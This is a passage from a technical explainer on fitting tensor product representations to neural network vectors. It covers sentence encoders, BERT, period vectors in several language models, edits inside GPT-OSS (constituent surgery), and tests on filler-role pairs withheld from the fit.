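| Bidirectional | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Bag of words | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Chance agreement on this task is about 0.33, so no scheme worked for Skip-thought. Tree roles fitted the two tree-based encoders best, as one would expect. But for InferSent, a bag of words came within 0.06 of the best scheme, though it had scored almost zero on digit lists where order mattered.

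High agreement is sometimes uninformative. On the paraphrase task, fits to the sentiment model agreed with it at least 98% of the time under every role scheme, but the classifier's own accuracy was only 0.66, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80. A classifier that always answered "yes" would get almost exactly these scores if two-thirds of the pairs were paraphrases, so this one would probably have given the same answer for nearly any vector.

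The researchers also tested the encoders with equations between sentences, such as

"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know"

If roles count from the left, each side reduces to "now" in third position, but if they count from the right, adding "now" changes the roles of the other words and the equation fails. An encoding that ignored word order would satisfy every equation in the test set, because the same words always appear on both sides, but none of the encoders satisfied them all. The two sides differed by 0.34 to 0.56 of the average distance between vectors for equations that hold with a bag of words, and by 0.24 to 0.44 for those that hold with bidirectional roles. The encoders therefore kept some information about order, even though most of the classifiers barely used it.

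McCoy and colleagues conjectured that these vectors are a bag of words plus incomplete structural information. They could not rule out that the vectors use roles they had not tried, or that the code is not a TPR. They suspected that the structural information was incomplete because of the training tasks, since Parikh and colleagues had reached high accuracy on the same inference data in 2016 with a model that ignored word order. The networks that sorted digits had also discarded most information about order when their task did not need it. This explanation suits InferSent better than Skip-thought, because a bag of words did not fit Skip-thought's vectors either.

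### BERT

In 2019 Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah applied the method to BERT, a transformer Google had introduced the year before. BERT reads text in both directions and places a special marker at the start of every input. Programs often use the marker's vector as a summary of the sentence. The researchers fitted TPRs to this vector using five role schemes. One scheme defined a word's role as its path through a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, with the main verb at the top.

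*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports that dependency trees gave the closest fit, but that the differences in mean squared error were very small. Without a test of behaviour, this is at best weak evidence that BERT uses tree roles.

Jawahar and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from BERT's layers. According to the summary in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they found surface properties such as sentence length in the early layers, syntactic properties such as tree depth in the middle layers, and semantic properties such as tense in the upper layers. The best role scheme could therefore depend on the layer as well as the network.

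### The vector at the final period

In August 2026 McCoy and colleagues reported fits to seven language models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each family, they took the latest release available when they ran the experiments and used the largest model in that release that would run on a single A100 graphics processor.

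They fitted the vector at the period that ends a sentence. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the period is the first token whose vector can reflect the whole sentence. Earlier work also suggested that information accumulates there. Razzhigaev and colleagues had reconstructed much of the preceding text from the vectors of punctuation marks, and two other groups had found information about a sentence's truth or sentiment in them.

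Language models have no component that reconstructs a sentence from the vector at its period, so the researchers had to build a decoder. For each model, layer and type of text, they trained a separate six-layer transformer to reproduce the preceding words from the period's vector alone. As in the list experiments, they then gave the frozen decoder fitted vectors and counted an output as correct only if every word was right.

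The researchers also rescaled each dimension of the vectors to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Language models' vectors often have a few dimensions that vary enormously but matter little for behaviour, and a fit that minimized squared error would otherwise concentrate on them. The rescaling is linear, so it does not change which vectors a linearly transformed TPR can match.

The study had three conditions, each with its own kind of text:

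- **Noun lists.** The input was "Here is a list of words:" followed by three to five different nouns from a set of 300. From the real vectors, the decoders typically reproduced more than 85% of the lists. Fitted vectors with bidirectional roles did about equally well. A scheme in which each noun's role is the noun before it did much worse, although it had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.
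- **Subject-verb-object sentences.** These followed the pattern of "The spy helped the poet", with 80 occupations and 16 verbs. The decoders reproduced every test sentence from the real vectors, and again from fitted vectors with the roles subject, verb and object.
- **Complex sentences.** A small grammar generated sentences with adjectives, relative clauses, passives and second clauses, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer." The decoders typically reproduced more than half of them from the real vectors. Bidirectional roles gave a strong fit, and the decoders even did better with these fitted vectors than with the real ones.

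The researchers tested five layers of each model, from the first to the last, and subject-verb-object sentences gave perfect scores at all of them. These sentences are a fairly easy test, because they contain only 176 distinct word-role pairs and the fit had 81,920 training sentences to learn them from. The complex sentences are a harder test, though they still come from one short grammar with about a hundred content words.

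### How much of the variation the fits reproduce

Zhang and McCoy measured R² on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" as well as on symbol lists. All combinations of 77 occupations and five verbs gave 29,645 sentences. They fitted the period vectors of three language models and the vectors of three embedding models, which developers train to represent a whole text with one vector, usually for search.

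| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.940 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.705 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.644 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because their training doesn't require the period's vector to represent the sentence. They took these vectors from the last layer, where the models use them directly to predict the next token.

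The missing variation is easier to interpret than usual because, with a fixed template, the three chosen words completely determine the vector. The fitted TPRs were large enough to assign any contribution to each word in each role, so what they missed must come from particular combinations of words, apart from rounding and imperfect training. In the language models, they missed between 26% and 36% of the variation.

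If every unit responded to just one of the 77 × 77 combinations of subject and object, the best possible sum of a subject vector and an object vector would explain less than 3% of the variation. The language models' vectors are much closer to such a sum than to that extreme, but the combinations still make up too much of them to ignore.

The combinations may still be important despite the perfect scores on subject-verb-object sentences, because the decoder in that experiment only had to name the three words. A language model also has to predict what is likely to follow, and "the doctor will call the lawyer" may raise expectations that neither noun raises alone. Such information could help the model without helping a decoder name the words.

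### Word order or syntax

The complex sentences make it possible to compare linear and syntactic roles. In simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word, so the two schemes give equivalent fits. Adding an adjective, as in "The polite spy helped the poet", makes the subject the third word. McCoy and colleagues wrote their own rules for the dependency trees and used each word's path to the root as its syntactic role. Bidirectional roles fitted the period vectors substantially better than these syntactic roles in all seven models.

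The schemes predict different effects when a sentence changes length. With syntactic roles, inserting "polite" before "spy" adds one term to the sum and leaves the others unchanged. With bidirectional roles, it also changes the role of every other word, since each is now further from the beginning or the end. The syntactic scheme is thus a stricter hypothesis about how sentences of different lengths are related, and the period vectors did not support it well.

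The decoder might have favoured linear roles because its task was to write the words in order. The researchers therefore trained new decoders to produce a syntactic analysis, either as a tree of nested phrases with labelled brackets or as a dependency tree. They gave these decoders the same fitted vectors, and bidirectional roles still worked best.

The period vectors may still contain syntactic information. The new decoders could often recover a tree from them, perhaps by reading out the words in order and then parsing the result, which a six-layer transformer should be able to learn for such a small grammar. The finding concerns how the vectors are organized, and it depends on one set of rules for drawing trees. A different syntactic analysis might fit better.

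Earlier research had found clearer signs of trees in the vectors of individual words. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a result from Hewitt and Manning, who looked for a matrix M that would turn distances between BERT's word vectors into distances in a dependency tree:

‖Mt<sub>i</sub> − Mt<sub>j</sub>‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here t<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>j</sub> are the vectors of two words in a sentence, and d(i, j) is the number of links between them in the tree. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns are one link from the verb and two links from each other. The formula holds exactly if the steps from "chase" to the two nouns have length 1 and are at right angles. In a middle layer of BERT, one matrix worked at least approximately for all sentences.

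The two findings are compatible. Hewitt and Manning's matrix can discard most of each vector, whereas a TPR fit has to reproduce all of it. Hewitt and Manning also studied the vectors of words rather than periods, in a model that reads in both directions. McCoy and colleagues suggest that syntactic structure might be more prominent at tokens other than the period, and their next experiment included such tokens.

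### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS

The period study has a further weakness. It shows that a newly trained decoder can use the fitted structure, but the language model itself might not use that structure at all. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which GPT-OSS-20b had to work from fitted vectors itself. It performed six tasks, illustrated here with slightly shortened examples:

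| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | A function that puts Q at the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Past to present | The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the spy. | The detective who recommends the astronauts recognizes the spy. |
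| Statement to question | The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician. | Would the professor who the painter will encourage visit the musician? |

All six tasks depend on structure. In the tense task, the model has to find each verb's subject, which is not always the nearest noun, to choose between "recognize" and "recognizes". In the code task, the prompt defines two functions and two lists, in varying order, and the model has to use the correct ones. GPT-OSS answered 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passive sentences correctly, and more than 96% of the examples in every other task.

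The researchers fitted a separate TPR for each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers. They did not change the vectors for the instructions and worked examples, because these are the same in every prompt for a given task. From the point where prompts begin to differ, they replaced the vector of every input token at every layer. The model then had to produce its answer from the replacements.

Each prompt stopped just before a fixed marker that GPT-OSS has to write ahead of its answer, so the model still computed its own vectors for the marker and the answer, using the fitted vectors of the input. This matters for arithmetic because a sum of separate contributions cannot generally contain a product. If a single number in the vector held the product of two inputs, the substitution identity would require 2×3 − 2×5 + 4×5 to equal 4×3, but the left side is 16 and the right side is 12. The fits worked well anyway,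 so GPT-OSS probably does not need to store the product while it reads the problem.

### What each token encodes

In the period study, one vector had to represent a whole sentence. In the second study, the researchers needed a hypothesis about what the vector of every token contains. They compared five role schemes, which differ most clearly in what they assume about a word in the middle of a sentence. For "The spy helped the poet", they assign these contents to the vector at "helped":

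| Role scheme | Contents of the vector at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | The, spy and helped, all with the same role |
| Linear, own word only | helped as third of three |
| Linear, all words so far | The as first of three, spy as second of three, helped as third of three |
| Task-specific, own word only | helped as verb |
| Task-specific, all words so far | The as subject article seen from the verb, spy as subject noun seen from the verb, helped as verb seen from itself |

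"Task-specific" roles are positions that matter for the task. For sentences they are syntactic positions, and for code they are positions such as the second letter in the list named x.

In the last scheme, each role combines the position of the word being encoded with the position of the token whose vector encodes it. In the vector at "helped", the role of "spy" combines subject noun with verb. In the vector at "poet", it combines subject noun with object noun. The vector at "poet" contains five pairs, one for each word of the sentence, and the vectors of all five words contain 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 pairs in total. If "astronaut" replaced "spy", one term would change in the vector at that position and in each later vector.

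The researchers had a linguistic reason for combining positions. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" describes the poet, so it should affect the vector of "poet" differently from the vector of "spy". There is also an architectural reason, since when an attention head compares a key with a query, the result can depend on the positions of both tokens.

Task-specific roles with all words so far gave the best fit in all six tasks. The largest gap between GPT-OSS's normal accuracy and its average accuracy with these fitted vectors was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The model could thus do nearly as well with sums of filler-role pairs as with its own representation of the input. This is stronger evidence than the period study provides, because the language model itself used the fitted vectors.

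The comparison with the "own word only" schemes shows that a single token's vector combines information from several words. GPT-OSS performed worse when the researchers removed the traces of earlier words from later vectors, even though its attention heads could have looked up each earlier word at its own token.

The evidence favoring task-specific roles over linear roles varies by task. In five tasks, the best scheme also had more roles than the linear scheme with all words so far, which might explain its advantage. In the syllogism task, the best scheme had fewer roles than that linear scheme (1,772 against 1,956). In the code task, even the task-specific scheme with own words slightly outperformed the same linear scheme, with 99 roles against 1,329. The number of roles therefore cannot explain the results in these two tasks.

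In the three language tasks, the linear scheme did almost as well as the task-specific scheme, which had somewhat more roles (for example, 1,130 against 993 for passive sentences). The fits alone are therefore very weak evidence for syntax over word order, although later edits to the model's vectors gave better evidence for syntactic roles in two of the tasks. The results may differ from those for the period vectors because of the choice of tokens, or because GPT-OSS had to transform these sentences rather than just read them. The two studies differ in both respects, so they do not show which explanation is right.

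### Templates and hand-written roles

McCoy and colleagues kept their material simple so that they could specify the fillers and roles in advance. They used only words that GPT-OSS treats as a single token, and in the language tasks they did not repeat a noun, verb or adjective within a sentence. Such material has few idioms, ambiguous words or long-range references, where a word's contribution is most likely to depend on its neighbours. The loss of accuracy was small on templates but may be larger on ordinary text.

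The researchers also wrote separate rules for assigning roles in each task. That is feasible for a Python program with two short functions, but nobody could do it for everything people type into a language model. Learning the roles from the network, as Soulos and colleagues did for SCAN, would avoid this problem. The amount of computation may be harder to reduce. The GPT-OSS experiments took just over 3,000 hours on graphics processors, so the researchers studied only one model in this way.

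They used the same roles at all 25 layers, although they thought different layers probably encode different information. As with bidirectional roles on lists, a fit can succeed even if its roles make distinctions that a layer does not encode. The results therefore do not show at which layer GPT-OSS identifies the subject of a sentence, or whether every layer encodes it.

The fits also do not show how the model constructs these vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to that of a biologist who describes the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow. GPT-OSS has no component that computes filler-role products, so its attention heads and other layers must produce something close to a sum of them in some other way.

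## Editing one constituent and observing the network's behaviour

Substitution accuracy tests a fitted vector only as a whole, so a correct output does not show that the network responds to the separate filler-role terms inside it. A more direct test is to take the network's own vector, replace a single term, and check whether the output changes as if the input had contained the new element.

### How constituent surgery works

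Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit and called it constituent surgery. Suppose that a TPR with left-to-right roles fits a network's vectors for lists of letters. Write target(Q, M, Z) for the network's own vector for Q M Z, and TPR(3rd:Z) for the fitted contribution of Z in third position. The fit then predicts that

target(Q, M, Z) − TPR(3rd:Z) + TPR(3rd:U) ≈ target(Q, M, U)

If the network reverses lists, its decoder should respond to the edited vector by writing U M Q.

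The edit does not assume that the network stores the third letter in any particular place. Take the earlier TPR for AB, in which A is [1, 2], B is [3, 1] and the second position is [0.6, 0.8]. To turn AB into AA, we subtract B in second position and add A in second position:

```
 AB            B⊗r2          A⊗r2          AA
 2.8  2.4      1.8  2.4      0.6  0.8      1.6  0.8
 2.6  0.8  −   0.6  0.8  +   1.2  1.6  =   3.2  1.6
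```

All four numbers change, although only one letter does.

A single successful edit would mean little, because we can turn any vector into any other by adding the difference between them. But surgery adds the same difference, TPR(3rd:U) − TPR(3rd:Z), in every list. If Z's contribution depended on the other letters, as coffee's depended on its container, adding this difference would work in some lists and fail in others.

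An edit can also fail where substitution succeeds. Let e(Q, M, Z) be whatever the fit misses in the vector for Q M Z. The edited vector is then

TPR(Q, M, U) + e(Q, M, Z)

so it combines the terms of the new list with the remainder of the old one. Substitution discards the remainder. Imagine a network that has, besides its terms for single letters, a signal for the combination of M and Z. A sum of single-letter terms cannot fully reproduce such a signal, so much of it ends up in the remainder. After the edit, the letter terms favour U while the leftover signal favours Z, and a decoder that relied on such signals would often write Z. Successful edits are therefore evidence that the part the fit misses has little influence on the output.

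McCoy and colleagues compare surgery with other ways of intervening on a network. Activation patching copies a vector from the network's processing of one input into its processing of another. Steering adds a vector that encourages some behaviour, often an average over examples of that behaviour. Distributed alignment search trains an analysis model specifically to make interventions work. Surgery instead takes its edit from an equation that the researchers fitted only to reproduce the network's vectors, so a successful edit confirms a prediction that the equation was not fitted to satisfy.

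### The first edits, on SCAN commands

Soulos and colleagues edited the encodings of their SCAN network, which translates commands into actions. In one example, they took the encoding of "jump opposite left", subtracted the term for "opposite" and added the term for "around". The correct output then alternates between turning left and jumping until the turns complete a circle. They swapped only words of the same grammatical category, and they did not replace "and" or "after" because doing so changes the roles of many other words.

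They also applied several edits in a row. In "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", they changed "run" to "look", "jump" to "walk", "left" to "right", "twice" to "thrice" and "opposite" to "around", and the network produced the correct actions after each edit. They describe accuracy across the whole experiment as high even for long series, with a standard deviation below 1% over three runs. Long series are a demanding test because the edits don't change the remainder, the part of the original vector that the fit missed. After five edits, the vector combines that remainder with terms for a command that shares only three of its eight words with the original.

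Some of these edits replaced more than one term, however, because the learned roles depend on neighbouring words. When changing "thrice" to "twice" makes two earlier words swap roles, the edit must update three terms. The words of a SCAN command are therefore less independent than letters with left-to-right roles, where changing a letter requires only one new term. Soulos and colleagues worked out the updates from their 47 rules, so their result supports the rules and the terms jointly.

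### Letter lists and the vectors at periods

In 2026 McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on their networks for copying, reversing and interleaving letters, using fits with bidirectional roles. They tested recurrent networks, multi-layer perceptrons and bottleneck transformers with a set of 1,000 edits, and accuracy was near-perfect for every architecture and task. They left out standard transformers, whose vectors each held a single letter, because an edit would have overwritten the entire vector.

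Zhang and McCoy's fits to similar recurrent networks missed 6% of the variation. If fits to the letter networks miss about as much, the edits show that the decoder almost always gives the right answer even when the unexplained part comes from a different list. Interactions may still exist, but they are usually too weak to change the output.

For the seven language models, McCoy and colleagues edited the vector at the final period. They used lists of five nouns and sentences with two clauses, such as "The spy helped the poet, and the baker called the captain." For each kind of text, they trained new decoders and fits. The fit for sentences had six roles, for the subject, verb and object of each clause. Each edit replaced one random noun, and the decoder had to reproduce the list or sentence with the new noun. In all cases, accuracy came close to the decoders' accuracy on unedited vectors.

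Like the period fits, these edits tested a new decoder rather than the language model itself. They show that the same fixed change swaps one noun for another regardless of the other words, at least as measured by a decoder that only names the words. The edits inside GPT-OSS avoid this weakness.

### Edits inside GPT-OSS

In the best-fitting role scheme for GPT-OSS, each word contributes a term to its own vector and to every later one. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues therefore had to edit the vectors at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the period. At "helped", they subtracted the term for "spy" as the subject noun relative to the verb and added the corresponding term for "astronaut". Changing this one noun across 25 layers meant editing at least 125 vectors.

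They tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. The table gives the kinds for which their main text reports separate figures:

| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace one number | 0.978 |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Code execution | Replace a letter in a list | 0.99 |
| Code execution | Change how often a function repeats a list | 1.00 |
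| Code execution | Call the other function | 0.95 |
| Code execution | Apply the function to the other list | 0.96 |
| Code execution | Move a letter to the other list | 0.950 |
| Past to present | Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Past to present | Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Past to present | Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

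Nine of these ten figures are above the overall average. If each row is one of the 31 kinds, the other 21 must average about 0.87. The average alone does not separate the possible causes of failure. Some failures may be the model's own mistakes, since GPT-OSS also gets some unedited inputs wrong, especially syllogisms. Others may come from errors in the fit, or from words whose contributions depend on context.

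The arithmetic edits show more than the edits to letter lists because the model has to calculate with the new number, whereas a new letter in a copied list only has to appear in the output. The correct answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14. When McCoy and colleagues replace the term for 3 with the term for 8, the answer should become −34, because the product changes from −12 to −32. The size of the change depends on the last number, which the edit leaves alone, so in −2 + 3 × −2 the same edit should lower the answer by 10 instead of 20. A vector that only pushed the model towards a particular answer, or towards smaller answers in general, could not produce both results.

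Edits to code can have even larger effects. In the earlier code example, a function puts Q at the front of S, M, V. The program could also define a function that reverses lists. If an edit puts that function's name into the call instead, the output should change from Q, S, M, V to V, M, S, although neither function's name appears in the output.

### Moving a word by changing its role

An edit can also keep the filler and change its role. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtract "polite" as object adjective and add it as subject adjective. GPT-OSS should then treat the sentence as "The polite economists stopped the tourists", which in the present tense is "The polite economists stop the tourists". Moving a relative clause can give a verb inside it a new subject, so the verb may have to change from singular to plural.

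The edit must be changing positional information that GPT-OSS learned to put into its vectors, because its designers did not build a position signal into them. The original transformer added a position vector to each token, but GPT-OSS takes account of position only when an attention head compares queries with keys. The tokens also keep their original order during the edit, so the attention heads' built-in position mechanism still treats "polite" as the fifth word.

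Changing a filler in GPT-OSS is less impressive than changing a role. The first of the 25 layers is the embedding layer, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is. Replacing 3 with 8 at that layer has almost the same effect as typing 8 instead of 3. A role edit cannot work this way, because the embedding layer gives "polite" the same vector wherever the word appears.

### Local and full edits

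McCoy and colleagues also repeated their GPT-OSS edits while changing only the vectors at the tokens they wanted to replace or move. These local edits worked almost as well as full ones for fillers, but much less well for roles. They concluded that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own token but spreads information about structure across many tokens.

The role scheme helps explain the difference. If "polite" had been in the subject, the vectors at "economists", "stopped" and the second "the" would all have included a term for it. In the original sentence those words come before "polite", and information flows only forwards, so their vectors have no such term. A local edit leaves these vectors unchanged, which makes them inconsistent with the edited vector in where they place the adjective. Replacing "spy" with "astronaut" creates a smaller conflict, because every later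 vector still encodes a subject noun in that place.

This may also explain why GPT-OSS performed worse when each fitted vector had a term only for its own word. The local edits suggest that the terms for earlier words mainly record how the words are arranged, while the model retrieves each word's identity from its original token.

The success of local edits to fillers shows that the later vectors' terms for the old word are unimportant only if those vectors kept the terms during the edit. GPT-OSS may have recomputed the vectors after the edit and updated the terms itself. The drop for roles is easier to interpret, because changing the moved word's own vectors was not enough to move it reliably, whether or not GPT-OSS recomputed the later vectors.

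### Sentence structure or linear position

Linear roles fit almost as well as syntactic roles on the three language tasks. The edits might therefore work by changing a word's linear position, with the syntactic labels adding nothing. McCoy and colleagues tested this for passive sentences and for the change from past to present tense.

An extra adjective shifts the words after it, so the same position can hold the subject noun in one sentence and the verb in another. The researchers compared matched edits, which fit the sentence's structure, with mismatched edits, which fit its word order but used the wrong structure. Both would work equally well if GPT-OSS tracked only word order, but only the matched edits would work if it tracked structure.

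In the passive task, matched edits succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Mismatched edits succeeded at most 7% of the time in seven of eight comparisons, but 53% of the time in the eighth, which involved relative clauses. The results were similar in the tense task, where mismatched edits almost never worked with prepositional phrases but sometimes had success rates of 38% or 39% with relative clauses.

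These results favour syntactic roles much more clearly than the fits did. If only linear position mattered, the two kinds of edit should not differ by 90 percentage points. The exceptions suggest that GPT-OSS does not fully separate the structural positions in some sentences with relative clauses, or that the fitted terms for those positions are too similar. The test covers only two of the six tasks, so the fits remain the only evidence for the role schemes in questions, syllogisms, arithmetic and code.

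### Activation patching from fitted terms

Zhang and McCoy used a similar edit to explain why activation patching works. They gave language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "linguist". A second prompt replaced "linguist" with "actor". In ordinary patching, they ran the model on both prompts and copied the vector at one token and one layer from the first run into the second. A restoration score measured how far the model's prediction moved towards "linguist".

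Patching worked best at the subject of the first sentence in early layers and at the last token in late layers. This is consistent with the model moving the noun's identity forwards to the position where it predicts the next word.

Zhang and McCoy then constructed one prompt's vector from the other's, without running the model on both. They fitted a TPR to each layer and exchanged the two subject nouns by adding or subtracting

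W((f<sub>linguist</sub> − f<sub>actor</sub>)⊗r<sub>subject</sub>)

They patched these constructed vectors into every layer and all 14 token positions, and compared the restoration scores with those from ordinary patching:

| Model | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The correlations look surprisingly high, given that TPRs fitted to the last-layer period vectors of the same three models failed to capture 26% to 36% of the variation. The fixed template probably explains much of the difference. The two prompts share 13 of their 14 tokens, and the constructed vector differs from the original in only one term. Anything the fit misses about the verb, the object or the rest of the prompt carries over unchanged, so only errors in the difference between the two nouns can affect the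 result.

The template also makes high correlations easier to obtain. The two prompts have the same first token, so patching there does nothing under either method, and patching has little effect at many other tokens. These patches raise the correlation without testing the fit, but they cannot account for all of the agreement. Even if the whole error for GPT-OSS-20B fell on a tenth of the patches, the average error there would be only about 0.014, on a scale where full restoration normally counts as 1.

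A more serious limitation is that this edit does not need a tensor product. If the training prompts combined every noun equally often with every verb and object, the best-fitting difference between "linguist" and "actor" as subjects would be the average vector for prompts with "linguist" as subject minus the average for prompts with "actor". The result, like the substitution identity, therefore concerns only whether a noun contributes nearly the same vector each time it fills a given role. Prompts that also differed in their verbs, objects and sentence structure would be a harder test of this, because their remainders would have less in common.

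### The causal objection after the edits

The edits answer part of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the constituents of a tensor product cannot affect what a network does. When researchers replace one term and keep the others, the output usually changes as the new filler or role requires. Soulos and colleagues cite Judea Pearl, who analyses causes through the effects of interventions. On that approach, a constituent has a causal effect if changing it alone changes the output, and many of the fitted constituents meet this standard.

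Fodor and McLaughlin could correctly reply that the researchers changed the whole vector and that the vector alone caused the behaviour, but Smolensky had already accepted this. He claimed only that constituents explain the behaviour, and the edits support that claim. The researchers needed to know which digit fills which role to predict which change to thousands of numbers would turn an answer of −14 into −34.

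It remains unclear whether the network itself operates on single constituents. A decoder could pass the surgery test by comparing each vector with a store of known vectors and writing the output that belongs to the closest one, because the edited vector for Q M Z lies close to the real vector for Q M U. Such a decoder would treat every vector as an unanalysed whole. The letter networks cannot work in quite this way, since there are about 309 million lists of six letters and the networks trained on only 50,000. But a decoder could still respond to larger patterns in the vector without isolating a single letter.

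To settle this, researchers would have to examine what the decoder computes from the vector, which McCoy and colleagues leave to future work. A reversing network would be a good place to start, because its first output letter is the last letter of the input. If the decoder's first step responds to the vector mainly along the directions that unbind the last position, and changes to the other letters don't affect it, then the decoder reads out that constituent separately from the others.

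## Tests on filler-role pairs the fit has never seen

Swapping Z for U at the end of a list requires a vector for U in third position, but that vector needn't have anything in common with the one for U in second position. A network could therefore pass all the tests so far with an unrelated vector for every combination of filler and role. McCoy and colleagues tested for a common rule behind the combinations by leaving some pairs out of the fit's training data and checking whether the fit could predict them.

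### How a fit can turn into a table of pairs

Suppose there are two letters and two positions, and every filler and role vector is one-hot, so that A is [1, 0], B is [0, 1], and the positions are also [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The product of A and the second position is then a matrix with a single 1 in its top right corner. Written as one long vector, it is [0, 1, 0, 0], and multiplying W by it returns the second column of W. Each of the other three pairs picks out a different column. W has become a table with one column per pair, and training can put any vector in any column, for example these:

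| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| A | [5, 1] | [0, 3] |
| B | [2, 2] | [7, −4] |

A's two vectors have no particular relation to each other, and neither do B's. The substitution identity still holds, because AA − AB + BB = [5, 4] − [12, −3] + [9, −2] = [2, 5], which is the vector for BA.

The same thing can happen without one-hot vectors. If the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too, then so are all their products, and W can map each product to any vector, regardless of where it maps the others. This is possible whenever the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles. Zhang and McCoy's fits to symbol lists, for instance, had more than enough dimensions for this.

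A good fit on familiar pairs thus supports additivity across pairs, meaning that each pair contributes the same vector whatever else is in the structure. Systematic binding within a pair is the further claim that the pair's vector is determined by a filler vector and a role vector that are also used in other pairs. The table above is additive but has no systematic binding.

Systematic binding predicts unseen pairs only when some of the filler or role vectors are linearly dependent. Suppose C's contribution lies halfway between A's and B's in every position for which we have data. If C has a single filler vector, halfway between those of A and B, then its contribution in second position must also lie halfway between theirs, at [3.5, −0.5]. A fit can predict this without seeing a list with C in second position. But if all the fillers and roles were linearly independent, the familiar pairs would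 not constrain the missing one, even in a perfect TPR. Success on missing pairs is therefore good evidence of systematic binding, but failure is weaker evidence against it.

### Two networks with known structure

McCoy and colleagues checked the reasoning on two networks built for the purpose, both of which copied lists of letters. The first network's encoder was a TPR. The second's had a random vector for each combination of letter and position, and added up the vectors for the list. The researchers left both encoders at their random starting values and trained only the decoders, because training might have pushed the second encoder's vectors into a systematic arrangement. Ten copies of each network learned to copy with more than 99% accuracy.

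TPRs fitted both networks well on familiar pairs. On withheld pairs, the fit to the first network still worked well, but the fit to the second failed completely. So of the two tests, only the one on withheld pairs can distinguish the two kinds of network. A trained network could fall between these extremes, though, with pair vectors that only roughly follow a common rule.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a transformer trained on the board game Othello. They used a probe, a small model that reads information out of a network's vectors. The probe had one vector for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the three possible states of a square. When the square vectors had 64 numbers, the probe merely restated 192 separate directions, one per square and state. A smaller probe still read the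 board with 99% accuracy, but a probe of the same form also reached 99% on artificial vectors built from a separate random vector for each combination of square and state.

### Withholding pairs from the fit

In the experiments on real networks, the target networks were trained on all combinations, and only the fit's training data left some out. The results therefore measure how a network organizes its vectors for combinations it was trained on, not whether it generalizes to new ones.

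In the letter lists used to train the fit, A never came first, B never came second, and so on up to F, which never came sixth. The researchers also withheld A as the sixth letter from the right, B as the fifth, and so on. All test lists had six letters, so each withheld pair was new to the fit whether the network encodes positions from the left or from the right. The researchers used the pairs with B and E to tune the fit and those with A, C, D and F for the final test.

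Sentences needed more care because two syntactic roles can share a linear position. If "doctor" never occurs as a subject but does occur as the object of a preposition, a fit could learn the missing pair through that overlap. To prevent this, McCoy and colleagues used rigid templates in which linear and syntactic position always coincide. In the passive task, for instance, the subject and object of every sentence both followed the pattern of "the librarian behind the painter who advised the reporter".

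They compared the results with the best accuracy a fit could reach without systematic binding. Suppose a network copies lists and the test list is A M C D Q W. The fit's training data never had A in first position, C in third or D in fourth, but did include the other three pairs. The decoder can therefore place M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three slots for A, C and D. If nothing indicates which letter goes where, it can only pick one of the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements at random, so the expected accuracy is 1/6. For n unseen pairs it is 1/n!, which gives 1/2 for two pairs, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five.

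With a single unseen pair, only one slot is left and the baseline is 1, so the test is informative only with two or more unseen pairs. The baseline is also generous, because it assumes that the decoder knows which letters are left over, which a fit with unrelated vectors could not convey. A decoder that filled three slots with random letters would be right once in 17,576 attempts.

Most networks did much better than the baseline. For letter lists, eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task had average accuracies well above it for the larger numbers of unseen pairs, although the ten runs sometimes differed a lot. The period vectors of all seven language models also passed the test, both for lists of five nouns and for sentences with four nouns, though the first layer sometimes scored at or below the baseline. GPT-OSS passed on five of the six tasks. I think this is the best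 evidence so far that these networks' vectors have reusable fillers and roles.

### The penalty on dimensions in use

Many of these results depend on an addition to the fitting method. A fit with long filler and role vectors can become a free table, while one with short vectors may be unable to match the network. McCoy and colleagues therefore kept the vectors long but added a penalty for every dimension that the fit uses:

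loss = mean squared error + λ(‖F‖<sub>2,1</sub> + ‖R‖<sub>2,1</sub>)

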